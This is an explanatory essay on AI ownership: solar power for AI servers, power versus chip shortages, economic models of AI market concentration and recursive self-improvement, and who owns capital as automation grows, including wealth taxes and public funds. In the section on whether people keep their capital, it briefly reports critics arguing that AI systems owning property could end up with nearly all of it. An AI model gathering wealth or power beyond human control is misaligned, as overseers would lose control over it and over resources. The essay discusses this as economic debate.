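The home server uses nearly nine times as much electricity as the average residential customer of an investor-owned utility. It needs about 120 solar panels of about 420 watts each, more than most roofs can hold, and about a dozen ordinary home batteries to get through one night. The real requirement is higher because batteries lose some energy, winter days are short, and a fixed roof gets less sun than a well-placed solar farm. If the panels average 15% of their rated output, the server needs 67 kilowatts of panels.

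A smaller machine is practical. A 500-watt desktop computer with one graphics card needs 2.5 kilowatts of solar panels and 8 kilowatt-hours of storage for the night. Many houses have room for that, and the computer can run smaller open-weight models.

The data centre needs 100,000 times as much of everything. Its panels would have more than a tenth of the total solar capacity under construction in the United States at the end of 2025. By a reasonable rule of thumb of 2.5 hectares per megawatt, they would cover 125 square kilometres. That much land is hard to find near a city, yet 19 of the 21 large AI data centres under construction in the country are within 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000 people, according to the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026).

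Small owners have two advantages besides modularity. An ordinary American house already has a grid connection big enough for a 10-kilowatt server, so its owner doesn't have to join a queue for one. A household also saves more than an industrial customer on each kilowatt-hour it generates, because it would otherwise pay a higher retail price. In 2024 the average price was 16.2 cents per kilowatt-hour for homes and 8.2 cents for industrial customers.

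But large owners can build more cheaply. A developer of solar farms buys panels in bulk and typically pays less than half as much per installed watt as an American household. It can also lease sunny land and combine solar with gas, batteries and a grid connection to supply power at all hours. The IEA expects data centres to have 20 to 25 gigawatts of battery storage by 2030.

Financing widens the gap between large and small owners, because large projects can get guarantees from chipmakers that homeowners can't get for solar loans. SB Energy, a SoftBank company, has contracts for 8.8 gigawatts of data-centre projects, mostly for OpenAI, although none is operating yet. To support these projects, Nvidia has reportedly guaranteed $105 billion of OpenAI's lease obligations. Cheap panels can help many people own the electricity for a household and a small AI model, but they are unlikely to disperse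 ownership of the power that frontier models use unless small owners pool their money.

### Is power or chip supply the tighter limit?

Owning power plants gives an AI company little advantage unless electricity is harder to get than chips. Amazon's recent experience suggests that it can be. TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026), citing internal emails obtained by Business Insider, reports that Amazon expected about $5 billion of Nvidia server racks in August 2026 and $3 billion more each month after that. Amazon has stored some racks in warehouses because certain American sites lack the power to run them. A company spokesperson called the storage "best business practice". The monthly deliveries equal only about a sixth of Amazon's planned capital spending, and some of those racks may be in use.

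Morgan Stanley expects that by 2028 American data-centre developers will lack about a third of the power that its forecast of chip sales would require. Half of the large data-centre projects announced in 2026 have not broken ground, according to 卜. The causes include a lack of power, shortages of labour and equipment, local opposition and permit delays.

In 2025, PJM, which operates the largest American grid, could not buy enough future generating capacity to meet projected demand. ERCOT, which serves most of Texas, forecasts a shortfall in summer 2028, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in*.

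These shortages occur mainly at times of peak demand, and the grid has spare capacity for most of the year. Hyperdimensional's *Out of Thin Air* describes an estimate by Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University that the United States could accommodate 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new users cut their consumption for 0.25% of the year, or about 22 hours. That capacity is almost as much as the 80-odd gigawatts of data centres that could come online by 2030, according to CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*. Developers would still need connections and local transmission lines, so flexible consumption would ease the shortage but not end it.

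Chips are scarce as well. The IEA expects a shortage of the fast memory in AI chips to last until at least the end of 2027. Europe 2031 assumes that bottlenecks in chipmaking, mainly in lithography, will slow the annual growth of world compute from about 2.2-fold now to 1.25-fold by 2031. It also argues that the supply chain is already running near capacity, so a new data centre in one region mostly takes chips from other regions.

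Amazon's behaviour fits this view. It used to take ownership of racks only when they reached a data centre, but now pays earlier, reportedly so that competitors don't get them first. It would have little reason to do so if chips were plentiful. Renting Nvidia's B200 chip cost $6.01 an hour in October, about 40% more than at its low in January, but this shows only that working chips are scarce, which is consistent with either explanation.

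Chipmaking probably limits how much compute the world can add, while electricity limits where and when companies can switch it on. The limit on electricity most benefits companies that already have connected sites. By Cleanview's count, Amazon has 13.9 gigawatts of data centres in operation, 69% more than Microsoft and about twice as much as Google or Meta. These sites also do work unrelated to AI. Still, Amazon owns only half as much AI compute as Google, so a power shortage would leave it in a stronger position than its share of the chips suggests.

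## Economic models of how many AI firms can survive

A company can own a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, only if it can pay to develop one. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) argue that AI's costs push the market towards a few large firms, even though competition was fierce when they wrote. Most of their argument is in words, but its core is a short formula.

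### The advantage of size

Training a model costs a fixed amount, *F*, whether one person or a hundred million people use it. Each customer adds a running cost, *c*, mainly for the chips and electricity that produce answers. A firm with *q* customers therefore has an average cost per customer of *F*/*q* + *c*.

Suppose two firms each spend $1 billion a year on training and end up with equally good models. One has ten times as many customers as the other:

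| | Small firm | Large firm |
|---|---|---|
| Customers (*q*) | 5 million | 50 million |
| Training cost per customer (*F*/*q*) | $200 | $20 |
| Running cost per customer (*c*) | $60 | $60 |
| Average cost | $260 | $80 |
| Result at a price of $100 | $800 million loss | $1 billion profit |

The small firm has to match the $100 price because its model is no better, and it loses $160 on every customer.

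The advantage of size shrinks when each customer costs more to serve. If that cost were $600, the averages would be $800 and $620, a much smaller gap in proportion. Someone who runs AI agents all day costs far more to serve than someone who asks a chatbot a few questions, so size may matter less for selling agents.

Prices seem to reflect this cost-spreading. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a statistical study of AI prices, found that a model that cost 10% more to train sold for only about 4% more.

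In 2024, however, Korinek and Vipra saw few signs that anyone was profiting from size. On a leaderboard where users compare two models' answers, OpenAI's best model had only a 55.3% chance of beating Google's. Many observers thought the leading developers' prices barely covered their running costs. Economists call this Bertrand competition, in which firms with near-identical products undercut each other until the price falls to the running cost. In the example, that price is $60, and both firms lose the entire $1 billion they spent on training.

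Such prices can last only while investors cover the losses. Epoch AI cites an "optimistic" projection from December 2025 in which Anthropic would lose $5.2 billion that year, before interest, tax and depreciation, on revenue of $4.5 billion. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes developers as being in a "commodity trap", in which competition from open models drives prices down while fixed costs stay enormous. If some firms leave the market, the remaining ones can raise prices. Today's fierce price competition is therefore weak evidence that the market won't become concentrated.

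### How many firms the market can support

A rough ceiling on the number of frontier developers is *M*/*F*, where *M* is what customers pay in total above running costs and *F* is what each developer must spend to keep up. If *M* is $12 billion and *F* is $1 billion, at most twelve developers can break even. If *F* then triples every year while *M* only doubles, the ceiling falls to eight, five and then three over three years. If *F* triples but *M* quadruples every year, the ceiling rises to 28 after three years.

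Korinek and Vipra do not know which will grow faster. They cite estimates that spending on compute for frontier models has roughly tripled each year and that the compute for Google's Gemini Ultra cost $130 million in 2023. They write that simple extrapolation could lead to trillion-dollar models by the end of the decade, but extrapolating from their figures gives about $350 billion in 2030, which is still more than almost any company could pay. They add that no cost can outgrow the whole economy indefinitely.

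At least for Anthropic, revenue has recently grown faster than costs. Its spending on compute is quadrupling each year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Its revenue that quarter was about $17 billion, nearly four times what it had projected for all of 2025. But Anthropic is one of the most successful developers, and the number of firms that survive depends on how the weaker ones do.

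The market for AI model services has become less concentrated. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* puts its Herfindahl-Hirschman index at 4,558 in early 2023 and reports a 54% fall over three years, to about 2,090. OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34%, while DeepSeek's rose from zero to 13% in 18 months. The market is still highly concentrated by the current American threshold of 1,800, and four firms hold 81% of it. The study calls it moderately concentrated, which is correct only under the threshold of 2,500 that American regulators used until 2023.

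### Scope, data and talent

Size brings a further advantage because the same model can edit a letter, check computer code and plan a holiday, which lets its developer spread the training cost over many industries. Economists call these savings economies of scope. Adapting the model to a particular industry costs extra, but far less than training a new one.

Customers nevertheless choose different models for different jobs. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied business use on Microsoft's Azure cloud and on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use hundreds of models. No model led in every use. Programmers preferred models close to the frontier, while translation and role-play ran mostly on much weaker ones. This leaves room for firms with cheaper or more specialised products, although such firms don't own frontier models.

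A shortage of training data favours companies that already have plenty. Google can train on YouTube, and Meta on Facebook and Instagram, while 79% of American news sites blocked OpenAI's data-collecting software, according to a finding cited by Korinek and Vipra. Developers can get around the shortage by having models generate training material, but that takes compute, so the advantage shifts to companies that own chips.

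Skilled researchers are scarce too, and they prefer employers with many chips and talented colleagues, so a newcomer usually has to pay them extra to move. Those who do move take their knowledge with them, as when former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Elon Musk's xAI had a model in the top three within 17 months of its founding in March 2023, which Korinek and Vipra take as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough can enter the market. But few people can spend that much, and fast entry doesn't always produce a lasting independent competitor, as xAI is now part of SpaceX.

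Many other developers have entered the market. In September 2023 the first draft of *Concentrating Intelligence* described a market in which GPT-4 was well ahead of all other models. By November 2024, 16 developers had released models that beat the original GPT-4. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of organisations offering models rose from 43 to 85 during 2025. But most newcomers released open models, and the number of closed developers hardly changed. Overtaking a model from the previous year is also easier than keeping up with the current leader.

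### User feedback and tipping

A popular model may improve faster because its developer trains it on users' corrections and ratings. The better model then attracts more users.

Gans's *Is market power in AI inevitable?*, a popular summary of his research that he had the chatbot Claude write, distinguishes the markets for training data, for the input data a working system needs for each new case, and for the predictions it sells. An incumbent often has the most training data, but a start-up that gets its product into use can catch up through feedback. The hardest obstacle may be the market for predictions, because an incumbent can build a mediocre AI system into a platform people already use, and a start-up's better system may never reach them.

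Korinek and Vipra cite Gans's result that feedback can even help the firm that is behind, if the returns to extra data diminish quickly enough. Suppose the first million conversations raise a model's accuracy from 60% to 80%, and the second million only to 83%. A rival with no data gains 20 points from its first million, while the leader, which already has a million, gains three from its next. Korinek and Vipra also think user data is not the main source of improvement in AI models.

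Their larger worry is that the market could tip, meaning that one firm's lead attracts so many customers that its rivals give up. Many digital platform markets tipped after years of heavy losses for every competitor. The causes included economies of scale, feedback from data, customers' reluctance to switch, and network effects, which make a service more valuable to each user as others join. Unlike a social network, ChatGPT works equally well whether or not your friends use it, so AI models lack one of the main causes of tipping.

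Firms' reluctance to switch models is harder to dismiss. Demirer and colleagues found that more than half of firms used only one model in a given month, and most of those that used several did over 90% of their work with one. Yet the leading model on OpenRouter usually lost the lead within a few months, and Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share at some point in 2025. OpenRouter makes switching unusually easy, so turnover is probably slower where an employer has bought one assistant for everyone.

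### One owner at several layers

Google designs AI chips, runs a cloud business, trains Gemini and puts it into Gmail. Economists call this vertical integration. Korinek and Vipra fear that an integrated company could refuse its competitors chips or cloud capacity, charge them more, or favour its own model in products that people already use. Their main example was Microsoft, which was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider while developing competing models of its own, though that exclusivity has since ended.

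A large company can also absorb a competitor without buying it. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI and paid the start-up $650 million for a licence.

Integration can also lower prices. If a cloud company adds 30% to its costs and an AI developer adds another 30%, the customer pays 69% more than the service costs to provide. A single owner of both may earn more by adding only one markup and selling more. It also has no reason to raise chip prices once the developer has built its systems around those chips, as an outside supplier might.

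Cloud companies earn money from hosting competing models, as Amazon, Google and Microsoft do with Claude, so they have a reason not to shut them out. But Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, points out that apparently competing models may depend on the same cloud provider or chip supplier. Counting models can therefore overstate how many owners have independent control.

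### When AI speeds up AI research

A developer with the best model can use it to build the next one sooner. Korinek and Vipra argue that the leader could keep extending its lead this way and eventually become a monopoly, if further progress doesn't become difficult too quickly.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when AI progress would keep accelerating without any extra staff or compute. They use elasticities, which give the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. Their condition can be written as

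*a* + *b* × *r* > 1

Here *a* is the direct effect of better algorithms on the pace of discovering new ones, *b* is their effect on AI's capabilities, and *r* is the effect of those capabilities on the pace of discovery. The value of *a* is usually well below 1, because the easiest ideas are found first. If *a* is 0.4, *b* is 0.5 and *r* is 0.8, the total, *a* + *br*, is 0.8 and progress slows down. If *r* rises to 1.4, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates.

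Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate the actual productivity increase at about 9% since coding agents appeared, based on reports of how much AI helps engineers. The data are poor and the effect has recently been growing, so they don't rule out that it will reach 15% soon.

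The same threshold matters for competition. Suppose two laboratories have equal staff and compute and learn nothing from each other, but one has algorithms twice as efficient as the other's. If the total elasticity is *E*, the leader's algorithms improve at 2^(*E* − 1) times the rival's percentage rate. That is 0.71 times at *E* = 0.5, so the efficiency ratio between them shrinks, and 1.41 times at *E* = 1.5, so it grows. The rival stays the same number of months behind either way, but when progress accelerates, each month brings a larger percentage improvement.

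A small lead becomes a lasting one only if the leader also keeps its discoveries to itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this with a grid of numbers showing how much each developer gains from its own work and from everyone else's. Developers gain more from each other's work when researchers change jobs, publish papers or release open models.

The rival must also be unable to compensate with more money, staff or chips. Nothing else must hold the leader back, such as a shortage of human judgement, data or compute for experiments. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* summarises an argument by the economist Phil Trammell that even millions of automated researchers might be limited by the difficulty of dividing up and recombining their work. Finally, the gains must matter to customers. Cunningham and colleagues warn that AI might become much better at AI research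 without becoming much better at other valuable work.

The lead changed hands often in 2025, which suggests that no developer had such an advantage then. This is weaker evidence about the future if AI keeps contributing more to research.

### Why AI gets cheaper while the frontier gets more expensive

The cost of getting a given benchmark score from AI falls about 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI found the cheapest way to reach various scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a PhD-level science test for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

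The cost falls by 66% a quarter at first and by 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a new level can briefly charge a premium before competition and better technology remove it.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates of the annual fall in prices, ranging from about threefold to 1,000-fold depending on the test and the level of performance. Prices may also have fallen partly because developers sold some services below cost, with investors covering the losses.

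Frontier developers are spending more than ever despite these falls. OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI, roughly triple the 2025 figure. A fixed level of performance is getting cheaper, but building the best model possible at the time is getting more expensive. Better chips and algorithms lower the cost of matching last year's performance, and developers use the same improvements to attempt more ambitious models. Customers then move to the newer models. Demirer and colleagues found that the average price customers paid per token (a small piece of text) had hardly changed, even though models as good as the best of 2023 had become about 1,000 times cheaper.

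Lower running costs don't necessarily help small developers. Epoch AI's figure concerns the cost of running models, which is *c* in the formula. If *c* falls from $60 to $6 in the earlier example, average costs fall to $206 for the small firm and $26 for the large one. The small firm's average cost goes from about three times the large firm's to about eight times.

A fall in training costs would help it more. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the compute needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, by a factor of 700 in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. A latecomer can therefore reproduce an old capability cheaply, but by then customers will pay very little for it. The original leader may also be able to supply it cheaply, which is why Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, thinks open models threaten frontier companies less than they appear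 to. Falling prices can give almost everyone access to slightly older AI while a few companies own the newest.

### Which remedies need compulsion

Governments can use competition law to block mergers that would leave too few independent firms. Korinek and Vipra want authorities to act before a deal closes, because undoing a merger can't erase the secrets the buyer has learned. They also want authorities to examine exclusive cloud contracts and hiring deals like Microsoft's with Inflection. These measures require legal power over unwilling companies.

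Interoperability, which lets customers switch models without rebuilding their software, can begin voluntarily. OpenRouter already offers one standard interface to hundreds of models. A dominant developer has less reason to make leaving easy, so the law may have to require it to. The European Union's Digital Markets Act imposes interoperability duties on large platforms, but only after they have met its criteria for three years, about twice as long as xAI took to reach the top three.

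Public-utility rules would require a developer to serve similar customers at the same price and stop it favouring its own products. These rules are inherently compulsory. They would give customers more secure access to AI, but would not change who owns it or who receives most of the income.

Most AI laboratories chose to publish their findings on model design fairly freely until ChatGPT appeared in 2022, then stopped as competition grew. Korinek and Vipra discuss compulsory disclosure of research and, in some cases, of data, though sharing data can conflict with privacy law. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) presents a model in which an incumbent reveals just little enough to make entry unprofitable, then charges a monopoly price. Forcing the incumbent to be more open can leave society worse off, partly because a new competitor has to spend money to enter. Korinek and Vipra also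 accept that governments may have to sacrifice some competition if sharing powerful models becomes too dangerous.

INET's *Neural Network Effects*, a summary of Korinek and Vipra's research, proposes that governments instead publish datasets or pay for shared computers. This would cost taxpayers money but wouldn't force AI companies to do anything.

Small firms could also lower their own fixed costs by training one model together. Ten firms with 5 million customers each would have the same $80 average cost as the large firm in the example. They would have to agree on the model and on who pays for it, and persuade competition authorities that they were not forming a cartel.

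## Economic models of who owns capital when machines replace labour

A market with many AI companies can still have very few owners. If ten rival developers each have a tenth of the market, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index is 1,000, the bottom of the moderately concentrated range. If the same ten people own all ten companies equally in a country of 1,000 people, the Gini coefficient for ownership is 0.99. A monopoly owned equally by all 1,000 people has an index of 10,000 and a Gini coefficient of zero. Ownership of real AI companies also overlaps. Amazon and Google compete with Anthropic and together own 28% of it.

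The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel conclude in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) that if machines could do all the work, then without heavy redistribution nearly everything would eventually belong to the people who were richest when the change came, or to their heirs. They build on Thomas Piketty's 2013 book *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, which argued that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next unless wars, spendthrift heirs or high taxes interrupt it. Trammell and Patel think this argument will probably hold in the future, although they think it was wrong about the past.

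The argument has four premises. First, machines become such good substitutes for workers that a shortage of labour no longer limits production. Second, the capital share, the part of national income that goes to owners of capital, then rises towards 100%. Third, ownership of capital is already very unequal. Fourth, rich owners save more of their income than other people and earn higher returns on their savings, so ownership keeps getting more unequal.

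### How easily machines replace workers

Capital here means everything productive except labour, from a barber's scissors to a data centre. Its share of income in developed countries has mostly been between 20% and 40%. Whether that share rises as owners accumulate more capital depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily firms swap between capital and labour. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, the elasticity is 2.

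Economists often describe production with a formula in which this elasticity is constant, called a CES production function:

*Y* = [*aK*^ρ + (1 − *a*)*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

*Y* is output, *K* is capital, *L* is labour and *a* is a number between 0 and 1. In a competitive market, workers and owners of capital each earn what an extra unit of their input adds to output. The capital share is then

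*aK*^ρ ÷ [*aK*^ρ + (1 − *a*)*L*^ρ]

Suppose capital and labour both start at 1 and *a* is one third, so the capital share is one third. Capital then grows tenfold while labour stays the same. If σ is 2, then ρ is 0.5 and 10^0.5 is about 3.16, so the capital share rises to 3.16 ÷ (3.16 + 2), or about 61%. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and 10^−1 is 0.1, so the share falls to 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 2), or about 5%.

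| | Capital share | Total wages | Total capital income |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 33% | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Tenfold capital, σ = 0.5 | 5% | 1.36 | 0.07 |
| Tenfold capital, σ = 1 | 33% | 1.44 | 0.72 |
| Tenfold capital, σ = 2 | 61% | 1.15 | 1.81 |

When the elasticity is 0.5, the owners have ten times as much capital but earn a fifth of what they used to. Trammell and Patel compare them to owners of desert oases who dig so many wells that the price of water collapses. When the elasticity is 2, wages still rise by 72%, so a falling labour share doesn't have to make workers poorer. The calculation already assumes perfect competition, so breaking up large AI companies wouldn't reverse the rise in the capital share.

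The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour seems to have been low in the past. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the American economy. They expect AI and robotics to change this, because a robot doesn't need a worker to operate it. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews several strands of economic theory and finds that fully automating production lowers labour's share of income in all of them.

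Those models may underestimate how much people want to deal with other people. Ben Thompson argues in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* that "humans want humans", and that AI art will make human art more valuable. He also points out that 81% of Americans worked in agriculture in 1810 and about 1% did two centuries later, as new kinds of work replaced farming. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas uses the term "the relational sector" for goods and services that people value partly for the human involved.

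Imas described some evidence for this in a conversation with Patel. He and his colleagues asked people how much real money they would pay for an art print. Participants offered much more for a unique print by a person than for a unique one by AI. Offers for the human print fell sharply when participants learned there were 500 copies, while offers for the AI print stayed the same. The relational sector could also include parts of ordinary jobs, such as a doctor explaining a diagnosis after AI has done everything else.

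Trammell takes this objection seriously in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He imagines consumers whose satisfaction is 10(1 − *e*^−*K*) + (1 − *e*^−*L*), where *K* is now the quantity of machine-made goods and *L* the quantity of human services. Machines can provide ten times as much satisfaction as people can, but consumers eventually have enough of what machines make. If the quantity of human services stays at one unit, consumers spend 9% of their money on them when they have one unit of machine-made goods, 52% when they have five, and 99% when they have ten.

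Even so, he expects the labour share to fall, because machines will keep inventing new things to buy. Coca-Cola's original drink fell from over half of American soda sales in 1940 to under 20% now because other companies developed so many alternatives, even though none of them can make the original. Human services also take up time that people could spend on better entertainment. But a new soda is a much closer substitute for Coca-Cola than a machine is for a friend or a priest. Imas says economists lack the data on consumer demand needed to settle the question.

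### How far the capital share could rise

The economist Brian Albrecht accepts that capital's share of income may rise but doubts that it will reach 100%. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he argues that a 100% share would require either machines to be perfect substitutes for people in every task or capital to grow without limit. The International Center for Law & Economics similarly objects that such forecasts depend almost entirely on the assumption of perfect substitution.

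Even if machines could substitute perfectly for workers, under the CES formula workers would still earn as much as equally productive machines. Their share of income would approach zero only as the machines multiplied, so the argument depends on how long owners keep adding capital.

Savers stop adding machines when an extra one no longer earns enough to cover its depreciation and the return they want for waiting. In the example with an elasticity of 2, an extra unit of capital earns 33% a year at the start, and this falls as capital accumulates, but never below about 11%. If capital depreciates by 5% a year and savers want a 5% return, they need only 10%, so they never stop and the capital share approaches 100%. If depreciation is 10%, they need 15%, and they stop when the capital share reaches 74%.

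AI hardware loses value much faster, because better chips soon replace it. Albrecht considers depreciation of 30% a year plausible, and Trammell and Patel cite the same figure for graphics processors. Adding 3% to compensate savers for waiting gives a required return of 33%, and accumulation in the example would then stop almost immediately. However, the example keeps technology fixed. Better AI would raise what each machine earns but also make old machines obsolete, and it is unclear which effect would be larger.

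Albrecht's objection matters more for the theory than for the question of who owns capital. A capital share of 74% would still be more than double today's, and most of the extra income would go to whoever owned the machines.

### Who owns capital now

Trammell and Patel put the US Gini coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income went to capital and everyone owned the same mix of assets, the income Gini would rise to about 0.75. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Their essay originally gave 0.83 for wealth, from a UBS report that is no longer online, but they now suspect that figure was wrong.

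But people don't own the same mix. The poorer half of Americans have about half their wealth in property, usually their own homes, and an ordinary house is of little use to an automated economy. Shares are much more concentrated:

| American households by wealth | Part of all publicly traded shares |
|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% |
| Next 9% | 39% |
| Next 40% | 6% |
| Poorest 50% | 1% |

If holdings were equal within each group, the Gini coefficient for share ownership would be 0.90. Trammell and Patel think the true figure is well above that, since holdings within the richest 1% are probably very unequal. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no shares at all.

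Other countries are often worse off by this measure. The economist Branko Milanovic calculates in *How to Control the Increase of Income Inequality Due to New Technologies?* (Social Europe, 2025) that 77% of households in advanced and middle-income countries receive $100 or less per person a year in cash from capital. The share is almost 60% in the United States and about half in Norway, South Korea and China.

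Measures of wealth inequality also depend on whether they count state pensions as wealth. City Journal cites research by Sylvain Catherine and colleagues, which found that the richest Americans' share of wealth has hardly changed in three decades if Social Security is included. Social Security then makes up about half the wealth of the bottom 90%. But a state pension gives people a claim on income, without ownership or control of capital. Taxes on wages also pay for most of Social Security, so its funding would shrink if machines replaced workers.

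Poor countries could lose their main way of catching up with rich ones. They have grown quickly by importing equipment that makes their plentiful labour more productive, but this would no longer help if machines could replace that labour. Trammell and Patel expect incomes to stay roughly proportional to the capital each country starts with. Countries rich in natural resources might do better, but natural resources account for only about 5% of world income, and foreigners own many of the resources in the developing world.

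### Saving, returns and inheritance

Small differences in saving can produce very unequal wealth. Suppose two people start with equal capital and both earn 10% a year. One reinvests half of this income and the other reinvests nine-tenths, so their wealth grows by 5% and 9% a year respectively. After 50 years, the one who reinvests more has (1.09 ÷ 1.05)^50, or about 6.5 times as much as the other. If that person also earns 12% instead of 10%, the ratio is nearly 15.

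Rich people have historically saved more. Piketty also found that the largest American university endowments earned the highest returns between 1980 and 2010, because they could afford better managers and a wider choice of investments. Many of the most profitable investments are in private companies, which ordinary savers usually can't buy into. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% now. Trammell and Patel attribute the rise partly to the growing importance of secret technology, which outsiders find hard to value.

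AI could also narrow the gap in returns by giving everyone good investment advice, in which case the relative fortunes of people who save equally would stay fixed. Scott Alexander discussed that possibility before Trammell and Patel wrote their essay, in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He gave eight reasons to doubt that today's rich would stay on top for ever, including human extinction, redistribution by governments and the colonisation of space.

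One of his reasons is that families divide their fortunes. If the saver in the example left everything to four children after 50 years, each would have only 1.6 times as much as the spender. Dividing the fortune doesn't narrow the gap if the spender also has four heirs, and Alexander thinks some rich families will avoid dividing their wealth. Trammell and Patel expect more rich families to use trusts that stop descendants from spending the fortune. They also think an heir who squandered a fortune could hardly recover, because nobody could earn another one by working.

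### Whether people would keep their capital

Several critics think the essay assumes away larger problems. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the conclusion follows if humans keep control of their capital and governments respect property rights without limit, but he sees no reason to expect either. He argues that if AI systems could own property, they would invest better than people and end up with nearly everything. He endorses the objection of the AI researcher Jan Kulveit, who expects the human share of capital to fall to about zero.

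Thompson finds it implausible that twenty-first-century property law would remain intact if AI could do everything. He also asks why it would matter who owned the robots if they met everyone's material needs. Mowshowitz would similarly be happy to let other people own galaxies if he had a long and prosperous life. He worries about inequality mainly because wealth can buy political power.

These objections limit the model to a possibly short period in which machines do most of the work and people still own them. Albrecht's middle case, in which labour still matters and property law is familiar, is closer to the world that today's tax proposals are meant for.

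### Taxing capital

Trammell and Patel recommend a global tax on capital that rises with wealth. A single country would struggle to collect it, because investors could build elsewhere. An investor who starts with equal capital in two countries could put all new investment in the one with lower taxes. At a return of 5%, the investor would have twice as much capital there as in the other after about a decade, and at a return of 100%, after a year. Automated factories could also operate almost anywhere, including at sea or in space.

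Albrecht argues that even a worldwide tax could hurt workers, since savers would build less capital in response. In the earlier example with 10% depreciation, savers want 5% a year after tax. If governments take half of capital income after depreciation, investments must earn 20% before depreciation and tax, instead of 15%. The economy eventually has 81% less capital and pays 42% less in wages than without the tax. The tax raises less than half of what workers lose, so even giving them all the revenue would leave them worse off.

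That result assumes savers always demand the same return, however rich they are. It also matters less once wages are a tiny part of income, since there is little wage income left to lose. Trammell and Patel accept that the tax would slow growth but think it is still worthwhile.

A tax on consumption would do less damage, and in the simplest version of their model a flat one does none. Taxes on land and natural resources would not drive investment away either, though they can't raise more than those resources earn. Governments could share the revenue from a consumption tax equally and give everyone a comfortable income. But in a note added in January 2026, Trammell and Patel point out that capital would still end up in a few hands if large investments earn more than small ones. To spread ownership rather than income, governments would have to redistribute capital itself.

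Trammell and Patel particularly favour taxing large inheritances and topping up small ones, because about half of what people leave is money they happened not to spend before they died. Mowshowitz replies that people may not die in a future where machines have replaced labour.

All these taxes are compulsory, and voters don't necessarily want them. In November 2026 Californians rejected Proposition 40, a one-time 5% tax on billionaires' wealth, by 52.8% to 47.2%. Its opponents spent $378 million, more than ten times as much as its supporters (Hwang, 2026, *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California's wealth tax. It worked*). Voters also passed a measure that makes future wealth taxes much harder to enact (ABC News, 2026, *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback*), but they approved a tax on high incomes (Hwang, Yu and Kuang, 2026, *Tax the rich — sometimes. California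 voters sent mixed signals with ballot measures*).

Proposition 40 would have done little to spread ownership. Its supporters wanted to spend the expected $100 billion on healthcare and education, and a fortune growing at 9% a year recovers from a 5% loss in about seven months.

### Public wealth funds

A government can also own shares on its citizens' behalf. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would make large AI companies hand over half their stock to a public fund (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). The bill would apply to companies with more than $200 million in annual AI sales, and its supporters hope to pay every American $1,000 a year, according to Fortune (2026).

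Dividends could cover the payments if the companies paid 5% a year. That would come to $350 billion a year, or a little over $1,000 each for about 340 million people. But few large technology companies pay close to 5%, and younger AI companies need their money for chips. The fund might have to sell shares to make the payments, which would gradually reduce the public's stake.

The bill would spread income more than control. According to Quartz (2026), a seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the fund's shares. A few appointees would gain great influence over every large AI company. Shares also don't always carry proportional votes; Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic, for example, carry none.

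About seven in ten Americans supported the transfer in a June survey, according to a separate Fortune report (2026). Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, argue that critics of public stakes in companies overlook the "civic dividends". Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, replies that AI companies are very different from the industries that finance most wealth funds. Norway's fund, for example, invests money from oil, which the country already owned.

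A fund can also grow without forcing companies to give up shares. In *A Piece of the Machine*, the British MP Liam Byrne (2026) describes his proposal for a National AI Dividend Fund, which would help finance AI infrastructure and share the wealth. If such a fund bought its stakes, companies could refuse to sell, though taxpayers might have no choice about contributing. AI companies may welcome public shareholders. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their difficulty in making a profit.

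### Share accounts and public listings

Universal share accounts would give citizens shares. Imas prefers this to a guaranteed income in one respect, because people who depend on government payments are at the mercy of whoever is in power, whereas the shares are their property. A future government could still confiscate the shares, but it would have to take something people already own.

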